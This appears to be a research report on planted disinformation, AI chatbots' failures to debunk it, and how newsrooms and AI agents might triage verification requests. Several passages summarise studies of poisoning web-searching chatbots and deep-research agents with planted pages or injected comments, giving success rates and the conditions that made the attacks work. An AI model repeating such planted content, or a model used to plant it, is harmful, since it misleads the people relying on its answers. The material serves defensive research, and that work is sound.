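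NewsGuard's later results don't show a clear trend. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, but the claims differed from those in earlier tests. Companies had also changed their chatbots. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that by August 2025 they declined fewer questions and could search the web, which made them more useful for some prompts but led them to amplify misinformation in others.

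### What one planted page or comment can do

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi invented 56 harmless false claims and published one web page about each. One claim was that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow were always red. After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone.

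The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, as a link, as content, or both. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared. Excluding those pages, the rate was 42%. Where a page was hosted greatly affected how often it appeared, but writing it to appeal to AI models had no detectable effect. Planted pages appeared most often for claims tied to a recent event and least often for loaded conspiracy questions.

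This 31% isn't comparable with NewsGuard's 33.55%, because Guerra and colleagues counted any appearance of the page, even in answers that cast doubt on it. Of the 149 answers that used or cited the page's content, 40 carried a warning. The other 109, about 22% of all answers, passed on an invented claim without one.

A sceptical tone from the user seems to have helped somewhat. About 15% of answers to sceptical questions, which are the closest to a verification request, passed on the content without a warning, compared with 25% for neutral questions. Two small effects explain the difference. Sceptical questions brought up the page slightly less often, and they drew more warnings when they did. Only the increase in warnings was statistically significant.

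The 25-day wait limits what the experiment can show about breaking news. Search engines indexed most of the pages within two days, but a campaign's fake may reach most of its audience before then. On the other hand, Guerra and colleagues published only one page per claim. Several pages that seem to confirm one another, like Operation Overload's, could make a chatbot less cautious.

AI research agents can also be vulnerable outside data voids. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech (2026), examined topics with plenty of existing material, such as antivirus software and restaurants. It found that agents often return to the same few Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to, even when users phrase their questions differently.

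The researchers then simulated a planted comment promoting an invented product or business. Their software added about thirteen words to a search result before the agent read it, so nothing false went online. When the agents received the altered result, between 38% and 51% of their reports mentioned the invented name. The overall rate was lower because searches didn't always return the page chosen for alteration. Co-STORM, one of the agents, received the altered page in 61% of runs, and 31% of all its reports mentioned the name.

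The experiments used three open-source agents running GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, although Indicator described an early version of this work as an attack on Google's AI Overviews. Testing commercial agents would have meant putting false comments on the live web, so Zhang and colleagues looked at those agents' citations instead. Pages that users can edit or add to made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% from OpenAI's equivalent. The risk may therefore depend heavily on how a company selects its sources.

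An invented restaurant is also easier to accept than an invented crime. The agents mentioned a made-up roadside assistance service much more readily than a made-up cryptocurrency, and they might be even warier of a news story. Removing all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. Simple detectors didn't reliably spot the planted text.

Research on poisoned evidence, including *Fact2Fiction* (2025), has found that planted documents can mislead even fact-checking agents that split a claim into parts and look for evidence on each.

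### Curated evidence and stronger models

If bad sources cause many of these failures, giving a checker good ones should help. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using more than 6,000 claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. They had fifteen models choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and scored them with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each rating equally.

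Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 without help. Versions with built-in reasoning scored 0.06 higher on average, and web search brought moderate and uneven gains. Giving the models summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles raised scores by 233% on average, and the best model reached 0.90.

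The starting scores are low partly because the task is hard. A model that answers "False" when PolitiFact says "Pants on Fire" gets no credit, though the difference hardly matters to most readers. In earlier research by other authors, GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate when it only had to choose between true and false.

The improvement is also less surprising than it sounds, because the database contained PolitiFact's article about nearly every claim in the test, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. To score well, a model had to find the right summary and copy the rating. The study shows that language models can do this kind of claim matching well, but not that curated evidence would help with a new fake for which the database has no entry.

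The models were GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and others from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, all from 2024 or early 2025. The finding that evidence matters more than a stronger model therefore applies to differences among those systems. Even among them, the benefit of the summaries varied by model. The smallest Llama gained 0.26, while GPT-4o mini gained 0.66.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with models from 2026, but newer results are mostly consistent with it. Guerra and colleagues tested more recent models and found that the placement of the planted page made a large difference and the choice of model made no reliable difference. The chatbots Full Fact tested often improved once its articles were online. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack that found AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are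 scarce.

A curated database protects against planted pages because a campaign can't add to it. But it won't cover every new claim, so a checker will still need the open web. Some fact-checkers make their work harder for chatbots to find by blocking AI crawlers, and ASL19 cites a survey in which 22.6% of organisations didn't know whether they blocked them.

### What tests with prompts can show about ordinary use

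These tests measure how often a chatbot fails when somebody asks a particular question. Estimating how many people it misleads also requires knowing how many ask such questions. Google told NPR that the test queries were "rare", and they probably are as a share of all searches.

If 2% of the roughly 8,100 daily requests to Grok estimated in the previous section concerned planted fakes, Grok would support a fake about eight times a day at the 5% failure rate from Alyukov and colleagues' test, and about 54 times a day at NewsGuard's rate. The 2% is a guess, and only the companies have the logs needed to measure the actual share. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

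A question that few users ask overall can still be common among people who have just seen a fake. They're likely to repeat its wording, as the people who searched for "engineered famine" did. When Guerra and colleagues added phrases from the planted page to a neutral question, the page appeared in 39.3% of ChatGPT's answers, up from 28.6%. Alyukov and colleagues point out that a chatbot is likely to cite propaganda only when a user asks something highly specific about a poorly covered topic. Seeing a planted fake can lead people to ask such questions.

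The audits by NewsGuard, NPR and Alyukov and colleagues also used only false claims, so a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. It would also have told people that the footage from Minab was fake. A useful test of a checker needs true claims as well, preferably some that look suspicious.

Published results go out of date quickly, partly because companies respond to them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Repeating those queries now would not show whether Microsoft's system handles new fakes any better.

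A failure rate also means little unless it is compared with that of the tools people would otherwise have used. NPR compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, and counted a search as a failure when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Someone who doubts a story may be better off asking a chatbot than searching, even if a quarter of the chatbot's answers don't clearly debunk the falsehood.

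Most of these tests recorded only a chatbot's first answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. A person can easily do that in a private chat, but people who come across a public reply to someone else's question will often see only the first answer.

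## How newsrooms decide what to check and what to publish

An editor who receives a verification request has to decide whether to spend staff time on it, and then whether to publish the result. Much of the advice on these decisions dates from 2018 to 2020, before Operation Overload began emailing newsrooms. This advice comes from interviews and professional experience, so it is better evidence of how journalists think about amplification than of which rules work.

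### The case for withholding coverage

*The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018) draws on interviews with 50 people who know the news media well. The interviews were about coverage of trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists around the 2016 American election. Most of the reporters were deeply concerned about publicising harmful or false material, and just as many were deeply concerned about not publicising it.

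Phillips warns that coverage can make a fringe group more visible than it would otherwise have been, lend credence to a false story, and encourage people to use the same tactics again. Operation Overload fits the last of these effects, since VIGINUM found that it targeted outlets more heavily once they had responded to it.

One interviewee suggested four questions to ask before reporting a falsehood. Has it reached people outside the community where it started? Would readers learn something worthwhile from the debunk? Could they do anything about the problem? Is dislodging the falsehood in some places worth the risk of entrenching it in others? If every answer is no, the story can wait. The fourth question resembles the break-even calculation, without numbers. The second rules out few stories, because almost any planted fake could teach readers something about stolen logos.

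Joan Donovan and danah boyd argued for strategic silence, which *Stop the Presses?* defines as "the use of editorial discretion for the public good". They base their case on the history of reporting on white violence and suicide. Newsrooms learned that covering Ku Klux Klan rallies served the organisers, and that the way they reported a suicide could affect the number of copycat suicides. In an opinion piece quoted in Read Write Respond's *The case for quarantining extremist ideas*, Donovan and boyd put the burden of proof on the publisher. They write that outlets that can't argue their reporting serves a just society "must opt for silence".

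The comparison with suicide coverage only partly fits. Copycat deaths happen because some readers imitate what they read about, but a reader of the mosquito-salon debunk has nothing to imitate. The people most likely to repeat the behaviour are those who sent the requests, because the coverage shows them that their requests work.

In *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, boyd (2018) recalls that people in the news business kept reacting with outrage to the term "strategic silence", however much she and Donovan stressed the word "strategic". One newspaper publisher replied that the Pentagon also regularly told him not to publish things. Donovan and boyd now prefer "strategic amplification", which reflects the fact that editors already choose which stories to make more prominent.

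This version of the argument also applies to how journalists tell a story. After a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto in 2018, many reports used the word "incel", which most readers had never seen. According to boyd, journalists could have explained his misogyny without giving readers a search term that led to the forums where it flourished. The searches for "engineered famine" described earlier support this advice.

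In the talk, boyd also argues that when news media deny a conspiracy theory, the people most open to it investigate, which produces a "boomerang effect". This claim is less well supported. The evidence is that searches for "crisis actor" rose after journalists rejected the idea that survivors of mass shootings were actors, which shows that the coverage made people curious but not what they believed afterwards.

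First Draft, a non-profit that trained journalists to deal with misinformation, gave editors a rule for when to report on a rumour. In its *5 Lessons for Reporting in an Age of Disinformation*, co-founder Claire Wardle describes a "tipping point". Reporting before this point draws attention to a rumour that might have faded, while reporting long after it is too late to stop the rumour. A rumour reaches the tipping point when it leaves its original community, starts moving fast on one platform or crosses to others.

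Wardle also offers some of the best evidence that hoaxers welcome debunks. When news outlets began fact-checking rumours about Emmanuel Macron's finances before the 2017 French election, users of the message board 4chan celebrated and called the debunks a "form of engagement". They were writing to one another, so they had less reason to pretend than the person who sent CORRECTIV a polite reply. But their aims differed from those of Operation Overload's staff, so their comments don't show what the staff want.

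The tipping point is hard to apply to a campaign that buys its audience. Kwan (2019), in *Responsible Reporting in an Age of Information Disorder*, gives the example of a false accusation shared five times, which is less newsworthy than one shared 5,000 times. At the average price the researchers in Riga paid for fake engagement, 5,000 shares would cost about €12.50. Kwan notes that trends are easy to manipulate and asks whether manipulation makes a debunk more or less urgent, but leaves the answer to newsrooms. Debunking a planted fake should usually be less urgent, because bought shares don't measure how many real people have seen the claim.

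Appearing on several platforms is no better a sign that a claim has spread, since Operation Overload posts its own material on Telegram, X, Bluesky and TikTok. More recent advice keeps the rule of waiting for a claim to spread but doesn't solve this problem. The Center for Journalism Ethics (2024) tells reporters that most disinformation doesn't deserve coverage and that they should wait until it is clear that a large audience will absorb the message.

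### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) distinguishes insertion points from breakouts, which look alike on a screen. An insertion point is a place where the operators put their material. A breakout happens when the material spreads organically from there into a new community. A campaign that posts the same video on four platforms has four insertion points and may have no breakouts.

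The scale has six categories:

| Category | What has happened | One of Nimmo's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform | A Polish operation that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours |
| Two | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out on any | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
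| Three | It breaks out on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before mainstream media reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it | A false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian-run website, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group "fake" |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The hacked Democratic Party e-mails of 2016, which led senior staff to resign |

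A category describes an operation at one moment, so an operation can move down as well as up. Few stay in Category Three for long, because a story that real users spread across several platforms tends to attract technology reporters. Nimmo therefore considers timely exposure most important in that category, which roughly matches First Draft's tipping point.

The mosquito-salon video probably belonged in Category Two among Western audiences before Ukrinform wrote about it. It was on Telegram and X, but there is no good evidence that real users there spread it to new communities. Its category in Russia is less certain because Russian media also spread the clip. If any of those outlets were newspapers or broadcasters, it had already reached Category Four there. Assigning a single category to the whole operation would obscure this difference, which matters to an editor whose readers are all in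 France.

Ukrinform's debunk then moved the video to Category Four outside Russia as well, because the scale counts coverage whatever its tone. Nimmo notes that even negative comment can help an operation if it introduces the operation to a new audience, and cites the many articles attacking Islamic State that built the group's reputation for online skill. An editor should therefore classify a fake before deciding whether to publish, because afterwards the newsroom's own article will be part of the evidence that the fake was important.

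Category Six, the top of the scale, is vague about whether an institution's denial counts as "concrete action". Latvia's armed forces, for example, denied the fake NATO shooting on the day it appeared. If a denial counts, any campaign can reach Category Six by accusing an institution that responds with one.

Investigators still use the scale. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* reports that in 2026 OpenAI put a Chinese operation against American data centres in Category One. The article mentions posts on both X and Facebook, which would make the operation Category Two by Nimmo's original definitions, so people may apply the lower categories loosely.

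EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compared six frameworks and found that only two gave clear guidance on how to measure impact: the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index. The index is meant for single hoaxes and might suit a planted fake better, but it relies heavily on engagement figures that a campaign can buy.

The scale also doesn't measure how much of newsrooms' attention a fake takes up. A fake that only fact-checkers see stays at the bottom, even if it occupies thirty newsrooms for a day. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the scale works poorly for operations that can succeed without wide exposure.

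### Ranking claims by harm

When two falsehoods are equally popular, editors need another criterion besides reach to decide which to check first. For *Misinformation as a harm*, Connie Moon Sehat and colleagues interviewed 23 fact-checkers in 15 countries about how they choose claims. All of them prioritised claims that could cause physical harm, such as false cures or rumours that provoke attacks. Few had a systematic method, and most decisions came out of discussion with colleagues.

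Money also affected which claims fact-checkers chose to check. Some interviewees worked with platforms that paid by the number of fact-checks, and they felt pressure to write as many as possible. Such payments give an organisation a reason to debunk planted fakes, because showing that a video never appeared on Euronews can be quick.

Sehat and colleagues then spent about a year turning earlier classifications of online harm, workshops with experts and the interviews into a questionnaire. Four reviewers with experience of fact-checking tried it and suggested changes. The result, called FABLE, has five dimensions. Here are some of its questions, with answers for the mosquito-salon video:

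| Dimension | A question it asks | The salon video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social fragmentation | Does the message fit a larger story about how the world works? | Yes, that Ukrainian refugees are cheats |
| Actionability | Does it call for action, or identify someone whom people might harm? | No call to action |
| Believability | Is good public information refuting it missing? | Yes, until somebody debunked it |
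| Likelihood of spread | Do known spreaders of questionable material push it? | Yes |
| Exploitativeness | Does it introduce fear or unease? | Somewhat |

The video does fairly well on this test because it came from a campaign. An invented event has no refutation at first, and Operation Overload's channels are certainly repeat spreaders. These are good reasons to monitor the video, but they don't show that publishing a check would reduce the harm. Interviewees made this distinction and explained that giving more visibility to a claim with little reach was counterproductive. A newsroom could use FABLE to decide what to investigate, then estimate organic reach before deciding what to publish.

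FABLE doesn't produce a single score, and one reviewer warned against adding up the dimensions. Sehat and colleagues compare a post claiming that COVID-19 vaccines make women infertile with a candidate's accusation that a rival committed sexual assault. Both may spread widely, and neither calls for action. The first may be more believable, while the second may do more damage to trust in elections. Which claim takes priority depends on how an organisation weighs physical harm to many people against harm to one person's reputation. The researchers think organisations should settle such questions through policy and consensus, not leave them to one person's judgement on a busy day.

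The evidence for the method is still thin. Sehat and colleagues acknowledge that four reviewers are not enough for a robust validation, and they didn't test whether the questionnaire led anyone to better choices. It also takes time to fill in, so a team of five may never use it. Eighteen of the 23 interviewees came from organisations with more than twelve employees, whereas most members of the International Fact-Checking Network have ten or fewer full-time staff.

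### Rules for reporting on Operation Overload

In July 2025, ISD proposed that researchers and media keep monitoring this campaign but report on it again only if real users engage with it in notable numbers, it changes its tactics, or a large dataset reveals patterns that would help platforms and users recognise its posts. ISD reasoned that regular reports on a campaign with so little impact could make it seem more influential, show its content to new people and reduce trust in information generally. For operations with limited reach, ISD preferred getting the posts removed to exposing them.

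The first condition is the most useful for an editor because it requires organic engagement, which excludes bought views. The third is much looser. ISD's later investigation of the German state elections could qualify because it found patterns in 269 posts, but by that standard nearly any research report would. The condition works better if it covers only patterns that are new or that help people detect something they would otherwise have missed.

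Atanasova and colleagues focus more on how to report a fake than on whether to report it. They ask journalists to be wary of reporting on isolated fakes, and to explain the wider campaign whenever they discuss a fake. An article on the mosquito salon would then be mainly about somebody impersonating Euronews, with the salon as an example.

This context may well make a debunk safer because it explains why the denial exists. The denials that Thomas and Autry tested had no such explanation. But nobody appears to have tested whether readers remember or believe a fake less when an article presents it as part of a campaign. The rule also makes a careful article slower to write, since the newsroom must first establish that the video belongs to Operation Overload.

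The two rules can conflict. A newsroom that always describes the campaign will keep giving Operation Overload the publicity that ISD wants to avoid. An editor can follow both rules by using ISD's conditions to decide whether to publish and the advice from CheckFirst and Reset Tech to decide how.

Little public evidence shows how DW, AFP or CORRECTIV apply such rules in 2026. The best-documented practice still comes from the Southeast European fact-checkers whom SEE Check interviewed. They routinely ignore the e-mails, which shows that newsrooms can turn down requests with little trouble, but not how they treat a fake that has started to spread.

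In 2026, Euronews waited to respond to the false report of a NATO shooting until it had more than two million views, though its article doesn't establish how many were real. Euronews was also unusually well placed to say that the report was false, because the campaign had stolen its logo. The Insider's headline that year about the fake celebrity videos, however, repeated their accusation. Kwan advises leading with the truth and keeping accusatory language out of headlines, and cites a 2016 estimate that nobody clicks on 59% of the links people post on Twitter.

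### Objections to silence

A newsroom that withholds a debunk may leave a data void for the people and AI checkers who look up the fake. boyd accepts that reliable outlets need to fill such voids, and points out that search engines depend on news coverage to do it. But the void does harm only when people search, and prominent coverage is one reason they do.

A sensible compromise is to publish a debunk without promoting it. The newsroom lets search engines find the page but keeps it off the home page, social media and news alerts. Most readers would find the page because they had already seen the claim, so the share who had seen the fake should be above the break-even values calculated earlier. The page has to contain the fake's distinctive words so that people searching for them can find it, but those words can go in the body instead of the headline. This approach exposes fewer new people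 to the fake but saves no staff time, so it suits fakes that the newsroom has already checked.

Silence is harder to defend when a fake video is used to accuse a real person. The France 24 journalist accused of commissioning graffiti, or the candidate from Die Linke accused of four offences, may want a public denial even if few people saw the video. Ignoring the claim keeps strangers from hearing it but leaves the person it names without that denial. Phillips records a similar worry among reporters that, without coverage, abuse becomes an abstract concept instead of something that happened to somebody.

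Phillips recommends asking the targets of harassment which details they are comfortable sharing, and some will prefer that nobody repeats the accusation. Atanasova and colleagues encourage people the campaign impersonates to demand that platforms act. But neither removing a post nor a private assurance from a newsroom helps with people who have already seen the post.

Kwan asks editors to consider who has seen a falsehood as well as how many people have. If 3,000 people have seen a fake about a candidate and most of them live in her constituency, a local newspaper may have many readers who already know about it, while a national one has almost none. The local paper could then publish a story about the fake, and the national paper could decide not to.

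Another objection is that hundreds of competing outlets will never all stay silent. Wardle writes that newsrooms often report a rumour for fear that others will do so first, and some of the reporters in Phillips's study feared that those others would cover it badly. In boyd's account, silence failed in the case of Terry Jones, the pastor of a tiny church in Florida who threatened in 2010 to burn the Quran. Most large outlets ignored him at first, but bloggers and smaller outlets covered the threat, which put pressure on the large outlets to follow. Jones called off the burning, attention faded, and in March 2011 he went ahead with it. At least twelve people died in the protests that followed in Afghanistan.

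However, when a large outlet declines to publish a claim, its own readers are less likely to see it, even if a smaller site covers it. This argument for silence is weaker than it was in 2018, because many people now get their news from social platforms. Phillips (2024), in *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification*, acknowledges that journalists' choices no longer shape public debate as they did even a few years earlier. The argument holds up better for planted fakes, which seem to reach few real readers on those platforms without help from the media.

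Newsrooms may also find it easier to share work than to agree not to cover a claim. Wardle suggests that they collaborate informally to compare their concerns about coverage. They could share finished checks in the same way, whatever each decides to publish.

The most serious objection is about power, because an editor who withholds a story makes a decision that readers can't see and so can't challenge. boyd calls newsworthiness subjective. One editor interviewed for *Misinformation as a harm* worried about colleagues choosing stories on personal judgement alone, and another interviewee wanted a process that let the whole team see why it had made each choice.

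Phillips now thinks that some outlets learned the lesson of 2018 "a little too well". By 2024 they had stopped reporting many of Donald Trump's false claims, which kept circulating among his supporters while other people had little idea what he was saying. What a presidential candidate tells supporters matters to the public even when it's false. The invented salon has no such importance, so silence is easier to justify for anonymous fakes than for the statements of powerful people. If a minister repeats a planted fake, that reason for silence no longer applies.

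Editors can make their decisions to withhold findings easier to check by recording the reason for each one and having a colleague review it if the claim later spreads. Every few months, they could also publish how many requests they received, how many claims they investigated and why they kept some results private. These summaries wouldn't repeat any of the fakes, and they needn't reveal how many views trigger an article.

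## How an AI agent should sort and answer verification requests

Several services already use software to sort verification requests. Most treat the number of people asking about a claim as a sign that it matters, and a campaign can inflate that number.

### Tiplines and claim matching

A tipline is a phone number or account to which people forward messages they want checked. Meedan's *Introducing Check Bot* describes software that compares each request with finished checks and collects new material for fact-checkers. In September 2025, 48 organisations were running Check, the platform behind the bot (Nyariki, 2025, *Fact-checking leaders discuss opportunities and pitfalls of AI*). Poynter reports that Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, also uses the requests to track trends in misinformation.

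*Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) studied a WhatsApp tipline from India's 2019 election that received about 88,000 text messages. The researchers used a language model to turn each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then sorted messages with similar numbers into 20,856 groups. A journalist examined the 559 groups with at least five different wordings. In 98% of them, the three messages sampled all made the same claim. Only 257 of these groups contained a checkable claim, and 114 were advertising or spam.

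The largest group of messages about the election gave voters false advice on what to do if their names were missing from the electoral roll. People submitted these messages 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages. Hundreds of near-identical requests can therefore come from ordinary people forwarding the same rumour, so repetition alone is poor evidence of a coordinated campaign.

Tiplines also receive popular rumours early. Among the images that people shared most in public WhatsApp groups, about 80% reached the tipline first. But only a quarter of the clusters of similar images on the tipline matched anything in the public groups. Most of the rest probably never spread widely, although the researchers couldn't see private chats. It therefore makes more sense to answer the sender at once and watch whether the claim spreads than to publish a debunk as soon as a tip arrives.

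False requests distort a tipline mainly by using up staff time, and genuine ones already use a lot. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) examined 580 tips sent to a group of Indian fact-checking organisations. A tipline could answer a familiar question immediately, but a new claim generally took a couple of days. About 66% of the tips were out of scope or lacked the information needed to check them.

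Shahi and Hale found no user who had sent tips to more than one organisation, whereas Operation Overload's operators wrote to many at once. Contacting many organisations may therefore be a better warning sign than repeated wording. However, the study's sample had only 451 users, and a worried reader could easily write to two newsrooms. To spot the pattern, organisations would also have to compare their senders, preferably through anonymous identifiers like the ones in the study.

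### Scoring models and fact-check chatbots

Other systems rank claims without counting requests. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) surveys models that judge whether a text contains a verifiable claim and how much priority it deserves. A campaign can raise a text-based score by writing a fake with precise figures and credible-looking sources, and it can buy likes or shares if the model also uses those.

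In November 2025 the European Fact-Checking Standards Network launched Prebunking at Scale, a tool that extracts claims from short videos, groups them into narratives and alerts fact-checkers when a narrative surges. It gives editors a risk score but leaves the verdict to them, as Nyariki explains in *The internet is breaking* (2025), an issue of the International Fact-Checking Network's newsletter. The tool measures how much material is circulating, so a campaign that posts dozens of different videos with the same message could trigger an alert. Editors would at least see those videos grouped under one narrative.

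According to Fact Crescendo's *Global Fact‑Check Chatbot*, the chatbot treats each typed question as a request and searches more than 600,000 existing fact-checks for the answer. False questions would do little damage unless fact-checkers used the chatbot's logs to choose which claims to check next. Its main weakness is that the database has no entries for new fakes.

Even a chatbot with good sources can match a question to the wrong person or event. Rai, a chatbot built by the Philippine news organisation Rappler, draws only on Rappler's archive, but it told Gemma Mendoza, who leads its development, that she was a widow. It had merged her with someone with a similar name. Her team raised Rai's confidence threshold for answering, and Mendoza told Nyariki that she was reviewing every response.

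### Requests for Community Notes

X has a formal system for counting requests. Under the pilot rules in X's *Request a Note*, an account with a verified phone number could make five requests a day. Volunteers with a good record, called Top Writers, saw an alert once a post had five requests or one for every 25,000 views, whichever was higher. A post with two million views therefore needed 80 requests.

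One advantage of this rule is that a campaign that buys views also raises the number of requests it needs. For a fake that few people have seen, however, five accounts are enough, and the same five could push five posts a day over the threshold. Verifying a fake account by text message typically costs about 50 cents, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks this market. X can lower an account's daily request limit if people don't think the posts it flags need notes, so the campaign would have to keep replacing accounts.

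Requests modestly increase how often volunteers write notes. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) compared Top Writers, who could see request alerts, with other contributors writing about the same posts. The alerts raised the rate at which Top Writers wrote notes by 32% (95% confidence interval 6% to 64%). *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only about 12% of posts with enough requests got notes as a result.

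Requests are also skewed even without a campaign to manipulate them. Pilarski and Pröllochs found that 76% of requests concerned posts in English, compared with 56% of notes. The average request concerned a post with 4.8 million views, about twice the figure for notes. An agent that followed requests would neglect other languages and spend much of its time on posts that are already widely seen. It is still unclear whether some of the requests were coordinated.

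Requesting a note spreads a fake much less than tagging Grok does. Only Top Writers see the alert, and a note that passes the rating process appears under the fake. False requests mostly waste volunteers' time.

AI note writers, bots that draft notes for humans to rate, also depend on these requests. At first they could write notes only on posts where users had asked for one, as heise online's *As moderation* explains, though X later gave the best performers access to more posts. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 31,464 of their notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Only about a fifth of these received a final verdict. Among notes that did, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of those by human writers.

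AI note writers seem to be better at answering a question than at deciding whether it needs an answer. When raters rejected an AI note, their most common reason was that the post, such as a joke, didn't need one. They gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings, and R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on those ratings. Mahadevan's *What X surfaces to AI Note Writers* found that 23.3% of the posts X offered to one bot contained no factual claim.

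Two newer features make the quality of requests more important. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that, since February 2026, a single request can make Grok draft a note that others then improve, although the requester must be a contributor with a record of helpful notes. Requesters can also suggest sources, and X's developer reference page, *Search Eligible Posts*, lists data fields for the suggested links and a count for each. A developer who treated a high count as a sign of reliability would give campaigns an easy way to plant sources.

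### A procedure for triage

An agent can combine the useful parts of these systems with the newsroom rules described earlier. Some of the steps below are better supported than others, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Match the claim to earlier checks | Established practice on tiplines |
| Look for coordination among the requests | Established practice for fact-checkers' e-mail; an inference for AI agents |
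| Estimate organic reach | Published proposal; the choice of signals is an inference |
| Weigh the possible harm | Established practice, with published proposals for doing it systematically |
| Decide separately whether to answer and whether to publish | Inference from the evidence on private answers and exposure |
| Choose the wording | Published advice, except for the wording of uncertainty, which is an inference |
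| Group repeated fakes into one campaign report | Published proposal |
| Send doubtful cases to a person | Established practice |

The agent should match each new request against finished checks and other requests. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021) extended matching to pairs of social media messages, including those in languages with little training data. An agent can therefore recognise that fifty people are asking about the same video before anyone has checked it.

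An old debunk probably still applies when a campaign reissues the same story with a different sum of money. But if a new missile strike resembles an old fake, reusing the verdict could lead the agent to deny a real attack. The agent should therefore state which claim was checked and when, so that the person asking can notice a bad match.

The wording of a request is weak evidence of coordination, because thousands of people type "is this true". Timing and account history are more informative, so the agent can check whether the requests arrived at regular intervals, whether the accounts existed a month ago, and whether they previously asked about fakes from the same campaign.

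If three hundred requests show signs of coordination, the agent should count them as one sign of interest. It should still treat the senders as it otherwise would, because some may be real people who saw the video after the bots had pushed it.

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests a day and a campaign planted 2% of them. A detector that catches 90% of the planted requests and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones would flag 180 planted requests and 490 genuine ones. If the agent refused every flagged request, 73% of the requests it refused would be genuine.

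**Organic reach.** Views should count for little because they are cheap to buy. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites prices from 2022–23 at which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Even comments, the most expensive of the three, cost only five cents each. Better signals include shares by established accounts in unrelated communities, and questions in people's own words from several places. Following up on an unanswered question, as users of the Indian tipline often did, is also some evidence of real interest.

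A platform could best estimate how many real people have seen a claim by asking a random sample of users, because a campaign can't choose who is in the sample. An outside agent will usually have only a rough range. If the range is 2,000 to 20,000 real viewers and publishing would be a mistake at both ends, the agent doesn't need a better figure.

The agent should judge a claim's potential harm by what someone might do after believing it, and how soon. If a false cure could injure people within days, the agent shouldn't wait for proof that the claim has spread widely before warning them. An accusation against a named person needs particular care, because both silence and publicity can hurt that person.

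**Answering and publishing.** Almost everyone who asks a genuine question should get a private answer, for the reasons given in the discussion of private conversations. Publication needs a separate decision, and it can take several forms:

| Form | Likely audience | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private answer | The person who asked | By default |
| Entry in a shared database of fact-checks | Other AI checkers and people who ask about the claim | When the evidence is solid |
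| Community Note | People looking at the fake | When the evidence is solid, at any level of reach |
| Public reply | Readers of the thread and some of the asker's followers | When a private answer is impossible or many readers need the correction |
| Promoted post or article | Mostly new people, if the fake is obscure | When organic reach is wide or the possible harm is serious |

The agent should choose the form of answer that reaches people who have seen the fake while showing it to the fewest others. Before promoting an article, it should estimate whether enough of the article's readers already know the claim to pass the break-even point. A database entry could fill a data void for chatbots without putting a story in anyone's feed. An AI writer's note on an image or video can appear on more posts than an ordinary note. X automatically attaches it to other posts with matching media, sometimes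 thousands of them, so a mistaken note would spread just as widely.

An answer should open with the fact and leave out any accusation the reader doesn't need. For the mosquito-salon video, a public note could read: "Euronews did not make this video. It reuses footage of an arrest that police in Gdansk, Poland, posted in 2021. A pro-Russian campaign has made many similar fakes." This note doesn't mention refugees, and it fits within the 280 characters X allows for an AI-written note, with room for the source link X requires.

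The agent should link to the evidence, never to the fake. It should name a campaign only if it has good evidence of the connection, since a familiar logo in the corner of a video proves little. If it can't settle the claim, it should say so and list where it looked.

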